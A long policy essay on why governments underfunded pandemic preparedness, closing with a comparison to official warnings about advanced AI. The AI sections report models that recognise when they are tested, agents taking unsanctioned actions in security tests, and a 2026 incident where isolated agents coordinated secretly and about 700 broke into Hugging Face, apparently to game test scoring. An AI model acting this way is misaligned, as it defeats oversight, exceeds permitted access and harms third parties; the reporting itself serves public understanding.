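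The individual parts of the index are more informative than the total. In the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, government effectiveness had one of the strongest negative correlations with deaths (−0.60). The correlation was weaker for emergency planning (−0.27) and close to zero for exercising those plans (−0.12). These figures are not adjusted for income, and it is easier to tell from public documents whether a country has held an exercise than whether anyone fixed the problems it exposed.

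## Why governments spent too little on preparation

South Korea and Taiwan paid for laboratories, contact tracers and command centres after outbreaks of their own. Most other governments did not, although economists had calculated by 2016 that pandemics cost the world far more in an average year than better preparation would. Explanations range from voters' habits to the way budgets work, and the evidence supports some better than others.

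### The cost of pandemics in an average year

The National Academy of Medicine's *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016), written by a commission set up after the Ebola epidemic, proposes that the world spend an extra $4.5 billion a year, about 65 cents per person, on public health systems, research and international coordination. The commission compared this with expected pandemic losses of more than $60 billion a year, averaged over many years, most of which have no pandemic.

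El Turabi and Saynisch (2016), in *Modeling the Economic Threat of Pandemics*, produced the $60 billion estimate by simulating 10,000 centuries with a 3% chance of a pandemic each year. They based the cost of each pandemic on estimates that the three influenza pandemics of the 20th century cost 0.7%, 3.1% and 4.8% of world output. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer:

- average loss per pandemic: (0.7% + 3.1% + 4.8%) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.9% of $74 trillion ≈ $2.1 trillion
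- expected loss per year: 3% × $2.1 trillion ≈ $64 billion

The World Bank had earlier estimated $30 billion. El Turabi and Saynisch thought their own figure was probably too low, because it covered only the first year of each pandemic and ignored smaller outbreaks. Despite its small death toll, SARS cost more than $40 billion, mostly because frightened people stopped travelling and shopping.

None of these figures includes a value for the lives lost. *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2016) added such a value, based on research into how much income people will give up to avoid a small risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $656 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they would together pay about $6.6 million to prevent one death. The paper assumed that people in poorer countries would pay a smaller share of their smaller incomes. The implied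 values in the table are for a 35-year-old.

| Country group | Expected pandemic deaths per year | Implied value of preventing one death | Expected yearly cost of the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 120,000 | $55,000 | $7 billion |
| Lower-middle income | 390,000 | $230,000 | $100 billion |
| Upper-middle income | 180,000 | $1.1 million | $200 billion |
| High income | 28,000 | $6.6 million | $180 billion |
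| World | 720,000 | – | $490 billion |

Lost income adds $80 billion, for a total of $570 billion a year, or 0.7% of world income. The journal version, *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2018), rounds the losses to about $500 billion.

High-income countries have 4% of the expected deaths but 37% of their cost, because deaths are valued by what people can afford to pay. That is a reasonable guide for a rich country's own budget but a questionable way to add up deaths across the world. Valuing every death at the low-income figure would reduce the total to about $120 billion, and using the high-income figure would raise it to about $4.8 trillion.

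The chance of a severe pandemic matters almost as much. Fan and colleagues defined a severe pandemic as one that kills at least 0.1% of the world's population (more than 7 million people at the time). Using an insurance modelling company's results, they put the chance at 1.6% a year, or once in 63 years. But their historical table lists seven influenza pandemics since 1700, and only the 1918 pandemic was that deadly, which suggests a chance closer to 0.3% a year. COVID-19, which is not influenza, has since caused a second pandemic on that scale.

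Neither team estimated how much of the loss better preparation would prevent, so the table shows how much of it the commission's $4.5 billion a year would have to prevent to pay for itself.

| Assumption | Expected loss per year | Share that $4.5 billion must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank, lost income only | $30 billion | 15% |
| El Turabi and Saynisch, lost income only | $60 billion | 7.5% |
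| Fan and colleagues, but with no severe pandemics | $40 billion | 11% |
| Fan and colleagues, but with a severe pandemic every 315 years | $145 billion | 3% |
| Fan and colleagues, with every death valued at $55,000 | $120 billion | 4% |
| Fan and colleagues, original estimate | $570 billion | 0.8% |

The economic case for preparation therefore holds even if the estimates of a pandemic's likelihood and the value of a life are far off. It depends more on whether the spending would have worked. COVID-19 also cost much more than the $3 trillion the World Bank had expected for a severe pandemic. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund estimated that lost output would reach almost $14 trillion by 2024.

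Actual spending was small by comparison. In 2016, the two main US federal programmes for state and local preparedness had budgets of $660 million for public health departments and $255 million for hospitals, according to the National Academies' *Global Health and the Future Role of the United States* (2017). Together, this was less than $3 per American, although it excludes the national stockpile and vaccine research. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimates that donors gave poorer countries about $374 million for pandemic preparedness in 2019, less than 1% of all health aid.

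### What voters reward

Politicians have little reason to spend on preparation if voters notice only the help that comes after a disaster. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this with data from about 3,100 American counties and the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they compared the vote for the president's party with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in the three years before the election. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election.

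Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the governing party's vote share by about 0.8 percentage points, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and neither did relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Voters therefore seem to have rewarded only payments to individuals, whereas laboratories and mask warehouses are shared goods.

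From 1985 to 2004 the U.S. federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) gives preparedness an even smaller share, 3%, for 1985 to 2010.

Healy and Malhotra also calculated what voters' indifference cost. They compared each county's disaster damage with preparedness spending in the previous two election cycles:

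- 1% more preparedness spending: $6.7 million
- damage prevented in the next cycle: 0.105% of $47 billion ≈ $49.4 million
- damage prevented per dollar: $49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

Flood defences last longer than four years, so the estimate also includes benefits from later four-year cycles, reduced for interest and wear. Each cycle's benefit is worth about two-thirds of the previous one's, and the total is about $15 per dollar spent. This famous figure is imprecise, because the margin of error on the 0.105% alone allows anything from about $3 to $27. It is also an average, and the next project on the list would probably do less good than those already built. Above all, it comes from floods, storms and other natural hazards, so it cannot show what a dollar spent on pandemic preparation would save.

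Later studies mostly agree that voters do not reward politicians for preparing for disasters. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied French mayors who stood for re-election between 2008 and 2020. They found that prevention plans protected municipal budgets from disasters, but voters did not reward the mayors for them. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) reports that mayors gain votes from a disaster only if it happens shortly before the election.

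*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) is the most serious challenge to the view that voters favour relief over prevention. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention before relief, while 20% would do the reverse. Respondents also read about an imaginary governor who raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention improved the governor's chances 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. The preference for prevention persisted in 2023, when COVID-19 was less on people's minds. Voters had also approved 82% of state referendums on disaster preparedness since 1990, though there were only 11, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects.

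These results are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. The survey told people what the governor had done, but few voters know how many masks their government owns. Politicians may also misjudge voters. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparation. A government that publicised its preparations might therefore get some credit for them.

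Voters can also punish precautions. *To Act or not to Act?* (2020) presents a theoretical model in which leaders lose office if a disaster strikes, but may also lose votes for measures that later seem unnecessary, as happened to France's health minister after swine flu. Yet elections explain large, visible programmes better than small decisions by officials, such as the French health ministry's choice in 2018 not to replace its masks, which hardly any French voters knew about.

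### Benefits that cross borders

Stopping an outbreak protects every country, including those that paid nothing. Suppose $1 spent on detecting outbreaks prevents $10 of expected losses worldwide. A country that would have borne 3% of those losses saves only 30 cents, so it does better to let others pay. Economists call this a public good, and the National Academy of Medicine used the idea to argue that rich countries should finance preparation in poor ones for their own safety.

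The theory fits the record of international funding. WHO's emergency fund never reached its modest $100 million target, although every donor would have gained from the outbreaks it helped to stop. But the United States, with about a quarter of world income, would get back roughly $2.50 in the same example and should have been willing to pay alone. Paying for the commission's whole programme would also have been in the collective interest of high-income countries, since $4.5 billion is a fortieth of what Fan and colleagues estimated expected deaths would cost those countries.

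Free-riding, in which countries leave others to pay for shared protection, explains the weakness of WHO and of surveillance in poor countries much better than it explains depleted stockpiles in Britain, France or the United States. Governments also neglected masks, hospital beds and tracing teams, which mainly protect the country that pays for them.

### Spending after an outbreak

Governments tend to increase spending on preparation just after a disaster and then cut it. In 2002, after the September 2001 terrorist attacks and the anthrax letters, the US Congress gave about $940 million to a programme that helps public health departments prepare for emergencies. It gave $515 million to a similar programme for hospitals in 2004. By 2016 the health department programme's budget had fallen by about 30% and the hospital programme's by about 50%, before allowing for inflation. Federal funding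 specifically for pandemic influenza fell even faster after 2006.

Some of this rise and fall in spending is sensible, because an outbreak provides new information about the risk, and a government that has built a vaccine plant does not need to build it again the next year. But a laboratory needs staff every year, and managers cannot hire permanent epidemiologists with a temporary grant. Falling budgets did the most harm where preparation depended on wages or on replacing stock.

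Public attention to disasters can also increase spending on relief rather than preparedness. Federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that critics of the response to the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had focused on the failure to help victims. Relief spending rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three years before the 2004 election. Between the same periods, preparedness spending, excluding grants to fire services, fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person.

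### Tight budgets and invisible success

A finance minister who lets a stockpile expire may hear no complaints for ten years, whereas cutting a hospital brings complaints from patients within days. When preparation works, there is no disaster to show that it was needed. Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked on the World Bank's response to avian influenza, wrote in a background paper for the Bank that governments also wrongly assumed health ministries had the risk under control.

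Budgets were tight after the 2008 financial crisis, when France and the United States both failed to renew their mask stockpiles. Yet governments were willing to accept large costs to prevent another banking crisis, which is also rare and just as invisible as a pandemic when it is avoided. Regulators made the world's 27 largest banks hold more funds to absorb losses. The National Academy of Medicine put the direct cost at about $17 billion and the lost economic growth at a further $20 billion.

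The contrast is probably because the banking crisis had just happened in the countries that wrote the rules, and because banks and their customers bore the cost of the rules instead of it appearing in a government budget. A shortage of money is also a poor explanation for the failures that would have cost the least to avoid. Assigning someone to each action from Exercise Alice would have cost almost nothing, and in 2019 Britain's emergency planners were short of staff partly because of Brexit.

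### Firms and spare capacity

Companies could have kept extra factories ready, but few could expect to profit from doing so. If a pandemic has a 3% chance of coming each year, a production line that costs $1 million a year to keep idle has to earn about $33 million in extra profit when a pandemic comes to break even. A manufacturer that charged enough to earn that much might face public anger or price controls.

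Prestige Ameritech, a mask maker in Texas, bought machines and hired workers to meet demand during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, then had to lay people off when hospitals went back to cheaper imports. Vaccine developers faced a similar problem. A team in Houston had a SARS vaccine ready for human trials by 2016 but could not find anyone to pay for the trials, because the disease had disappeared.

This convincingly explains why firms did not prepare, but governments can pay for capacity that the market won't support, as the United States did for anthrax treatments. They seldom did the same for masks and tests.

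### Scores without money

British and German officials both acknowledged that putting a pandemic at the top of a risk register did not provide money to prepare for it. Ministry officials still had to use the risk score to request funding and persuade the government to approve it over that year's other requests.

A high risk score could still influence spending, as it did with Britain's influenza drugs and vaccines. France failed to preserve its mask stockpile even though it had a dedicated agency. If funding automatically followed scores, departments would have a reason to exaggerate their own risks. A more practical rule would be to estimate the cost of each missing capability and require a minister to either fund it or record a refusal.

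### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

After Ebola, the World Bank tried to avoid these obstacles by raising money before an outbreak and setting the conditions for its release in advance. Its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility combined insurance with a smaller amount of cash from donors (World Bank, *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*). Jim Yong Kim, then the bank's president, said in 2017 that money would now go out with the first case of Ebola (Insurance Journal, *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped*, 2020).

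The insurance came mainly from bonds. Investors lent $320 million for three years and would lose some or all of it if a large enough outbreak reached poor countries. In return they received premiums of 6.9% or 11.5%, depending on the risk they took, according to Bloomberg Markets' *Do Pandemic Bonds Work?*. The safer bonds raised $225 million and the riskier ones $95 million, so the cost was:

- $225 million × 6.9% + $95 million × 11.5% ≈ $26 million a year

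Separate insurance contracts added another $105 million of cover. Germany and Japan paid most of the premiums.

The conditions for a payout filled much of a 386-page prospectus. The bonds would pay for a coronavirus outbreak only if at least 12 weeks had passed since it began, deaths exceeded a set number, the disease had spread between countries, and cases in the poorest countries were still rising. For Ebola, at least 20 people had to die in a second country. By August 2019 Ebola had killed more than 1,800 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo but hardly anyone across the border, so the bonds paid nothing, although the cash fund provided some help. Mukesh Chawla, a World Bank adviser, defended the scheme to Financial Advisor as a way to fill the gap between an initial outbreak and large-scale humanitarian aid.

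COVID-19 met the conditions for a payout from the World Bank's pandemic bonds on 31 March 2020, according to Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*. The poorest countries then had 4,653 known cases. An outside company had to confirm the figures. Artemis reported that these countries had 35,195 known cases by 24 April, more than seven times the earlier count. On 27 April, 88 days after WHO had declared an international emergency, the World Bank (2020) announced $195.84 million for 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

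The World Bank's pandemic bond scheme was a reasonable deal for its donors as insurance. Al Bawaba's *Pandemic Bonds* (2020) puts the interest paid to investors at more than $114 million, well below the eventual payout. But that was partly luck, because the pandemic came a few months before the bonds expired. The payout was also tiny compared with the $160 billion that the World Bank Group promised for COVID-19 from its other programmes.

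The delay was harder to fix than the price. Investors wanted payouts to depend on a rare event that an outsider could verify, whereas health officials needed money while the outbreak was small and the evidence unclear. Jonas argued in *Nature* that the bank had made the bonds attractive by making a payout less likely. Euromoney's *Coronavirus* identified another flaw in the conditions, which relied on confirmed cases. A country too poor to test could appear to have no growing outbreak, which would delay the payment meant to help it.

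GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* agreed that the World Bank had designed the bonds badly, but argued that their failure did not discredit disaster bonds in general. Such bonds may suit earthquakes and hurricanes, which do their damage before the money arrives, but they are a poor way to stop a disease whose cases double every few days. Jonas (2019), in *Pandemic bonds*, wanted the bank to finance ordinary public health and veterinary services instead, citing the bank's own estimates that these return 25% to 88% a year. The World Bank closed the facility in April 2021 and did not replace the bonds.

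### The case for spending little

Low spending could be defended. The 720,000 deaths a year that Fan and colleagues expected from pandemic influenza are an average over rare disasters, while tuberculosis was killing almost a million people every year and HIV 1.6 million. The best malaria programmes save a life for about $5,000. At that price, $4.5 billion a year would save 900,000 people annually, more than preparation could save even if it prevented every pandemic death.

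However, those programmes could not spend billions of dollars at such a low cost per life, and the comparison leaves out the trillions of dollars in lost income. Rich governments were also not choosing between buying masks for their own people and buying mosquito nets for other countries, and they routinely spend far more than $5,000 to save a life at home. The argument is strongest for a poor country with many preventable deaths, where hiring another nurse may do more good than writing a pandemic plan.

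The National Academy of Medicine argued that too much preparation would do little harm, because disease surveillance and clinics also help against tuberculosis and malaria. This is true of clinics and laboratories, but not of stockpiled influenza drugs, which treat neither disease.

Uncertainty about what to buy is a better defence of low spending. Before 2020 nobody had good evidence on how many deaths a given sum would prevent, and even after COVID-19 researchers disagreed about whether countries with higher preparedness scores had done better. Governments might also have spent extra money preparing for the wrong disease. In a 2018 article, Fan and colleagues concluded that preparation should focus most on influenza. A government that followed this advice would have spent more on the kind of influenza preparations Britain already had.

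That uncertainty justified caution about a large general increase in spending, but not the neglect of cheap measures that would help against almost any respiratory virus, such as replacing expired masks, reserving laboratory capacity and deciding who would pay in an emergency. Preparation fell furthest short on these measures, which were worthwhile regardless of the value placed on a life or the chance of another pandemic like that of 1918.

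### The Pandemic Fund and the cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2021 a panel co-chaired by Lawrence Summers, one of the economists behind the $570 billion estimate, reported to the G20, a group of large economies. It called for at least $15 billion a year in extra international funding for five years, more than three times what the National Academy of Medicine had proposed. Of this, $10 billion a year would go through a new fund, with each country contributing an agreed share so that none could rely on the others to pay.

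In June 2022, the World Bank's board approved what became the Pandemic Fund, which pays for surveillance, laboratories and health workers before an outbreak. This is close to what Jonas had wanted instead of bonds. AMSA International's *World Bank Board Approves New Fund for Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness and Response* quotes David Malpass, the bank's president, promising additional long-term money to help poorer countries prepare. But contributions are voluntary. The fund awarded $885 million in its first two rounds, in 2023 and 2024, which is less than 5% of the $10 billion a year that the panel had wanted over that period.

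Donors then cut back. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimates that health aid of all kinds fell by 21% in 2025, to about $39 billion, mostly because the United States gave less. In August 2025 the US health department also began winding down 22 projects on messenger RNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million, although the same technology had produced the first COVID-19 vaccines. WHO's member states approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21% less than planned. At the same meeting they agreed to raise their membership dues by 20%, four times the smallest increase the panels on Ebola had asked for.

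## Official warnings about advanced AI and the pandemic comparison

Since 2023 the British and American governments have also published warnings about advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. These warnings are vaguer than the pandemic entries that Britain got wrong. None of the main public documents gives a likelihood, and most are more like foresight reports than risk register entries. Researchers and campaigners have compared them with the pandemic warnings before 2020, usually to argue that governments are about to repeat a mistake. The comparison is fairly good for understanding how governments handle warnings, but much weaker for judging whether a warning is right.

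### AI in the official documents

AI first appeared in Britain's National Risk Register in August 2023, as Tech Monitor reported, but did not get its own entry. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) assesses 89 acute risks, meaning sudden events that may need an emergency response. Apart from a passing mention in the foreword, it discusses AI only in a few paragraphs on chronic risks, which gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. Owen (2023) pointed out in *Climate change dropped from government risk register* that the same edition removed chronic risks from the scored list.

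The UK government said AI might, for example, spread misinformation or, if handled badly, make the economy less competitive. It promised an international summit and a central team to monitor AI risks. The *National Risk Register 2025* repeated the two examples in the same sentence. By then officials had assessed the chronic risks separately, but the results were still classified.

A public version, the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, followed in July 2025. It covers 26 risks and has four pages on AI, which deal with biased decisions, job losses, disinformation, fraud and cyber attacks. A diagram adds the design of biological weapons. The four pages do not mention loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Officials gave no probabilities for any chronic risk because they thought probability estimates worked less well for slow,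 systemic problems. They listed some measures against AI risks but warned that these were examples and might not be current policy. The workshop instructions contain the nearest thing to an AI scenario, in which criminals use ransomware designed by AI and firms can't hire enough people to defend themselves.

Ministers plan to publish a new analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which could mean 2029. By the government's own figure, the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. Over four years that comes to:

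- 48 months ÷ 4 or 3 = 12 to 16 doublings
- 2¹² to 2¹⁶ ≈ 4,000 to 65,000 times as much computing power

If growth were half as fast, the increase would still be 64- to 256-fold. In 2024, British officials could reuse their 2011 estimates of influenza's severity without much harm, but an AI scenario will go out of date much sooner.

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from the Cabinet Office, Jarvis (2026) replied that the science department kept a separate AI risk register that already included such scenarios. The government does not appear to have published that register. The new National Risk Register came out on 14 July, and in the accompanying guide the government still classed AI as a chronic risk and warned that it makes cyber attacks faster and easier for less skilled attackers.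 Departments must now show how AI could worsen the acute risks they are responsible for, which is an improvement on 2023.

The two international documents on record for 2026 are no more specific about likelihood. The British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the experts recommended several layers of protection, including tests for dangerous abilities and incident reporting. AI Governance Tracker's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, records their view that systems at the time could not cause a full loss of control but were improving in relevant ways. Some models could also distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss.

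The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave AI about a page in its annual threat assessment in March. Much of that page covers military and intelligence uses of AI and the advantages of keeping the American lead, which China aims to take by 2030. The agencies also said it is essential that humans keep control of the machines, but they didn't describe how humans might lose that control. *Global Trends* has been cancelled, so the agencies have no regular public report that looks further ahead.

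| Document | Likelihood | Scenario | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK register, 2023 | None | None; two examples of harm | None named | A summit and a central monitoring team |
| UK register, 2025 | None | None; the same two examples | None named | A separate assessment of chronic risks |
| Chronic Risks Analysis, 2025 | None | Possible trends and a workshop example | None named | Examples that may not be current policy |
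| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | No single figure | Several kinds of harm, including loss of control | None; written for all governments | Layers of safeguards |
| US threat assessment, 2026 | None | None | None named | Keep humans in control and keep the American lead |
| Guide to the UK register, 2026 | None for AI itself | AI as an aid to cyber attackers | Each department, for AI's effect on its own risks | Monitor AI and show its effects |
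| *For comparison:* pandemic, UK register, 2026 | 5–25% over five years | Half the population falls ill | A lead department | Plan for staff absence, broken supply chains and more |

Loss of control also fits badly into the register's method. Officials score a cyber attack by weighing the attackers' intent and ability against the weakness of the target. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, might break into a computer to finish its task, leaving no hostile group whose intent officials could assess. The register's category for accidents suits this better, but its new entry on digital failure draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, which did not involve a system pursuing a goal.

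The public documents understate what Britain is doing. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models and works with companies and the national security agencies, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer (Narayan, 2026). In another answer the same day, Narayan said the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress. Britain therefore has specialists and a department working on AI, but a hospital or council reading the National Risk Register would learn almost nothing about what to prepare for.

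### Who compares AI with pandemics

The best-known comparison is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories were comparing the scale of the dangers, not how governments had handled them. Pandemics had been a priority on paper for years, so treating AI as governments treated pandemics in 2019 would not have achieved much.

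In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argued that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the world over years instead of days or weeks. People who expect this to be safer argue that society could learn from weaker systems, notice warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. She argued that governments had all three advantages with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. They had seen SARS but did not apply its lessons to a virus that spread differently. Western governments had at least a month's notice from China, and in March commentators were still comparing the disease with flu.

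Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the two cases differ in three ways. COVID-19 had given governments many new problems at once, which he did not expect AI to do. He expected people to have longer to make decisions about AI. He also said that developers could prevent AI problems, which is hardly possible with a pandemic.

His third point is the strongest, because a company can choose not to release a model, but nobody can stop viruses from mutating. The second is less convincing now that British ministers plan for very rapid progress. The first is hard to judge, though an AI system that can recognise when it is being tested is a new problem by most standards.

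The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) examined how the government handles such risks, with AI as one of its case studies alongside biosecurity, infrastructure and the nuclear, oil and gas industries. The committee heard 85 witnesses between November 2020 and June 2021. It found that officials assessed all these risks through the same faulty system, in which they gave too little weight to unlikely but very harmful events, neglected long-term risks and kept too much secret. This argument did not depend on AI resembling a virus. The committee wanted less forecasting of separate emergencies and more general resilience, which would help with a power cut whether or not AI caused it. But general resilience would do little to prevent a developer from releasing a dangerous model, because it mostly helps after something has gone wrong.

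The same year, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther argued more hopefully in *Future Proof* that COVID-19 gave Britain a rare chance to prepare for other extreme risks, including those from AI. Two of them worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. When the government took chronic risks out of the register in 2023, the think tank asked it to assess those risks over 15 to 25 years and to include the extreme ones.

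More recent work is about AI emergencies. In September 2025, the think tank published a report on AI security incidents, which Whittaker summarised for a law firm in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The report applied lessons from COVID-19 and found that the government lacked powers it would need in an AI crisis. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on an online forum, asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency. WHO's director-general makes that decision for disease outbreaks, but most governments ignored the January 2020 declaration for weeks, so giving someone the same role for AI would not be enough on its own.

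Chatham House recommends that governments draft AI agreements and emergency powers in advance, drawing on COVID-19, the 2008 financial crisis and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack. Its model is a treaty amendment on refrigerant gases, which the United States had drafted years before countries were ready to adopt it in 2016. Britain's draft Pandemic Influenza Bill is another good precedent, because it saved time in March 2020. Chatham House also suggests that emergency powers could come into force automatically under set conditions, and that including AI in national risk registers might help to define those conditions. The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how this can go wrong, because their payout conditions were precise enough for investors but took too long to be met in an epidemic. There is not yet an agreed measure of an AI emergency, even one as basic as a count of cases.

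### Where the comparison holds

The closest parallel is in who is responsible for each risk. The UK government states in its resilience action plan that every risk in the classified assessment has a lead department that plans for it. Chronic risks were removed from that assessment in 2022, so the rule no longer covers AI as a risk in its own right. The science department keeps the AI register, but other departments are responsible for the cyber attacks, weapons and frauds that AI might make worse. Before COVID-19, Britain gave the health department sole charge of a problem that was too big for it. With AI, the greater danger is that each department will handle its own part and leave the rest to others, much as nobody took on the actions from Exercise Alice.

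Officials also show signs of relying on one scenario, which in Britain is a cyber attack. Ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre wrote to business leaders in April 2026 to warn that new models could find weaknesses in software, which used to require rare expertise, according to IT Security Guru's *UK Government Sound Alarm Over AI Security Risk* (2026). In the US assessment, the scenario is competition with other powers for the lead in AI. Both concerns are reasonable, as the concern about influenza was. Defences against hackers would also help against a runaway agent, just as influenza plans helped with hospital beds in 2020, but they would not show whether a model was behaving well only because it had detected that it was being tested.

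In 2023 Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) consulted more than 50 experts and wrote five scenarios for AI up to 2030, ranging from systems that behave unpredictably to a future in which AI disappoints. It attached no probabilities to them and warned that there were no agreed measures of dangerous characteristics. None of the five became a scored entry in the public register. German officials had similarly described their Modi-SARS scenario well but had not decided what to do about it.

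The parallel with pandemic exercises is mostly untested because there is little public evidence of governments rehearsing an AI emergency. The nearest equivalent is model testing, where the record on openness is better than Britain's was with Cygnus, which the public could read about only after a leak and a legal fight. Public Digital's *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026) describes how the AI Security Institute published a detailed technical report after AI agents took unsanctioned actions during its routine cyber tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar disclosures.

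The last similarity is in funding. The House of Lords committee found that British governments had long had little incentive to spend on risks that might never happen, especially unlikely ones. Spending on pandemic preparedness has risen since COVID-19, and Defence Online (2026) reported about £1 billion for it alongside the new register. No AI disaster has yet given ministers the same reason to spend on AI risks.

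### Where it breaks down

Pandemics have a base rate, although it rests on only four influenza pandemics in 101 years. Nobody can calculate one for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. Sceptics sometimes treat the absence as reassuring, but it is very weak evidence. Suppose capable chatbots have been in wide use for four years, since late 2022, and that the chance of catastrophe was the same each year:

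- chance of four quiet years at a yearly risk *r*: (1 − *r*)⁴
- at *r* = 53%, the chance of four quiet years is still about 5%

By the usual statistical standard, the record rules out only a yearly risk above 53%. It provides almost no evidence for or against a risk of 1% or 5%, and today's AI systems differ from those of 2022. Planners had the same problem with coronaviruses before 2020, but they could reason from SARS and MERS, and they knew what a pandemic caused by another virus looked like.

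Expert opinion is a weaker guide to AI risk than it was to pandemic risk. Virologists disagreed about timing and severity, but hardly any doubted that another pandemic would come. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median answer was 5%. Other researchers were asked only about cases caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one. The answers are therefore poor evidence of how large the danger is, though they are good evidence that many researchers take it seriously. The disagreement has persisted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sets out three views of where AI is heading and tells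 policymakers that they must act under uncertainty.

The remedies are also less certain. In 2019 a health minister who wanted to prepare for a respiratory virus could buy masks, reserve laboratories and train contact tracers, all of which would have helped. For AI, Chatham House recommends automatic circuit breakers, shutdown switches and teams of experts who can respond quickly across borders, but it acknowledges that much of the technical equipment does not yet exist on a large scale. This uncertainty gives governments a better excuse for delay than France had for not replacing its masks, though it is a weaker excuse for not funding research into what works.

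Profit is a bigger difference than any of these. Nobody earns money from coronaviruses, and the main obstacle to preparing for a pandemic was that it cost a little and had no visible reward. AI companies do earn money from the systems that might prove dangerous, and governments want the growth. Jarvis promised in one sentence to protect citizens from advanced AI and to make the most of its economic potential. The US intelligence agencies want the country to keep its "first-mover advantage". A government that slowed AI down would give up something voters and investors can see, which is much harder than paying €27 million for masks. The profits help in one respect, because AI companies can afford safety work that no mask maker could have financed.

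Many of the warnings also come from AI companies. Some critics suspect that executives talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, or to invite rules that smaller rivals could not afford. Others reply that a business rarely volunteers that its product might kill people. The executives' motives do not determine whether the warnings are true. American mask manufacturers were right, although they stood to gain, when they asked the government to restock in 2009, and so was a German supplier that warned of shortages in February 2020 and also stood to gain.

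Claims about advanced AI are harder for governments to check than claims about mask supplies, which health officials could verify by counting the boxes in a warehouse. Chatham House notes that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, so a government often has to rely on the firm it is trying to supervise.

### A warning chosen because it came true

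The most damaging objection to the comparison is selection bias. People compare AI with pandemics because the pandemic warnings came true, and choosing an example after seeing the result can make any warning look wise. They could have picked the swine flu alarm of 1976, when no pandemic followed, or any of the dozens of forgotten dangers in old foresight reports.

This objection completely refutes one version of the argument, that COVID-19 makes an AI catastrophe more likely. People who doubted the AI warnings in 2019 should not have changed their minds because of the pandemic.

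The best reply is that the comparison concerns what officials did before they knew the outcome. Before anyone had heard of COVID-19, Britain had set up a board after Exercise Cygnus, but it had gone a year without meeting. German officials had recorded that the Modi-SARS analysis still lacked an evaluation, and France had decided not to rebuild its mask stock. These would have been failures to follow up even if the Wuhan outbreak had died out. The 2013 complaint by Britain's chief scientific adviser also concerned the whole risk assessment, not only its pandemic entry.

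The reply doesn't remove all the bias. Historians know about the blank column in the Exercise Alice report because a public inquiry could demand papers, and the inquiry existed because so many people had died. Nobody has searched as hard through the files on risks that never materialised, or on warnings that officials quietly dealt with. The pandemic record can therefore show that a government may rank a danger highly for 15 years and still neglect it, but not how often that happens.

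### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two events in 2026 offer evidence about AI that does not depend on the pandemic comparison. In July, the same month as the new UK register, AI agents in a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

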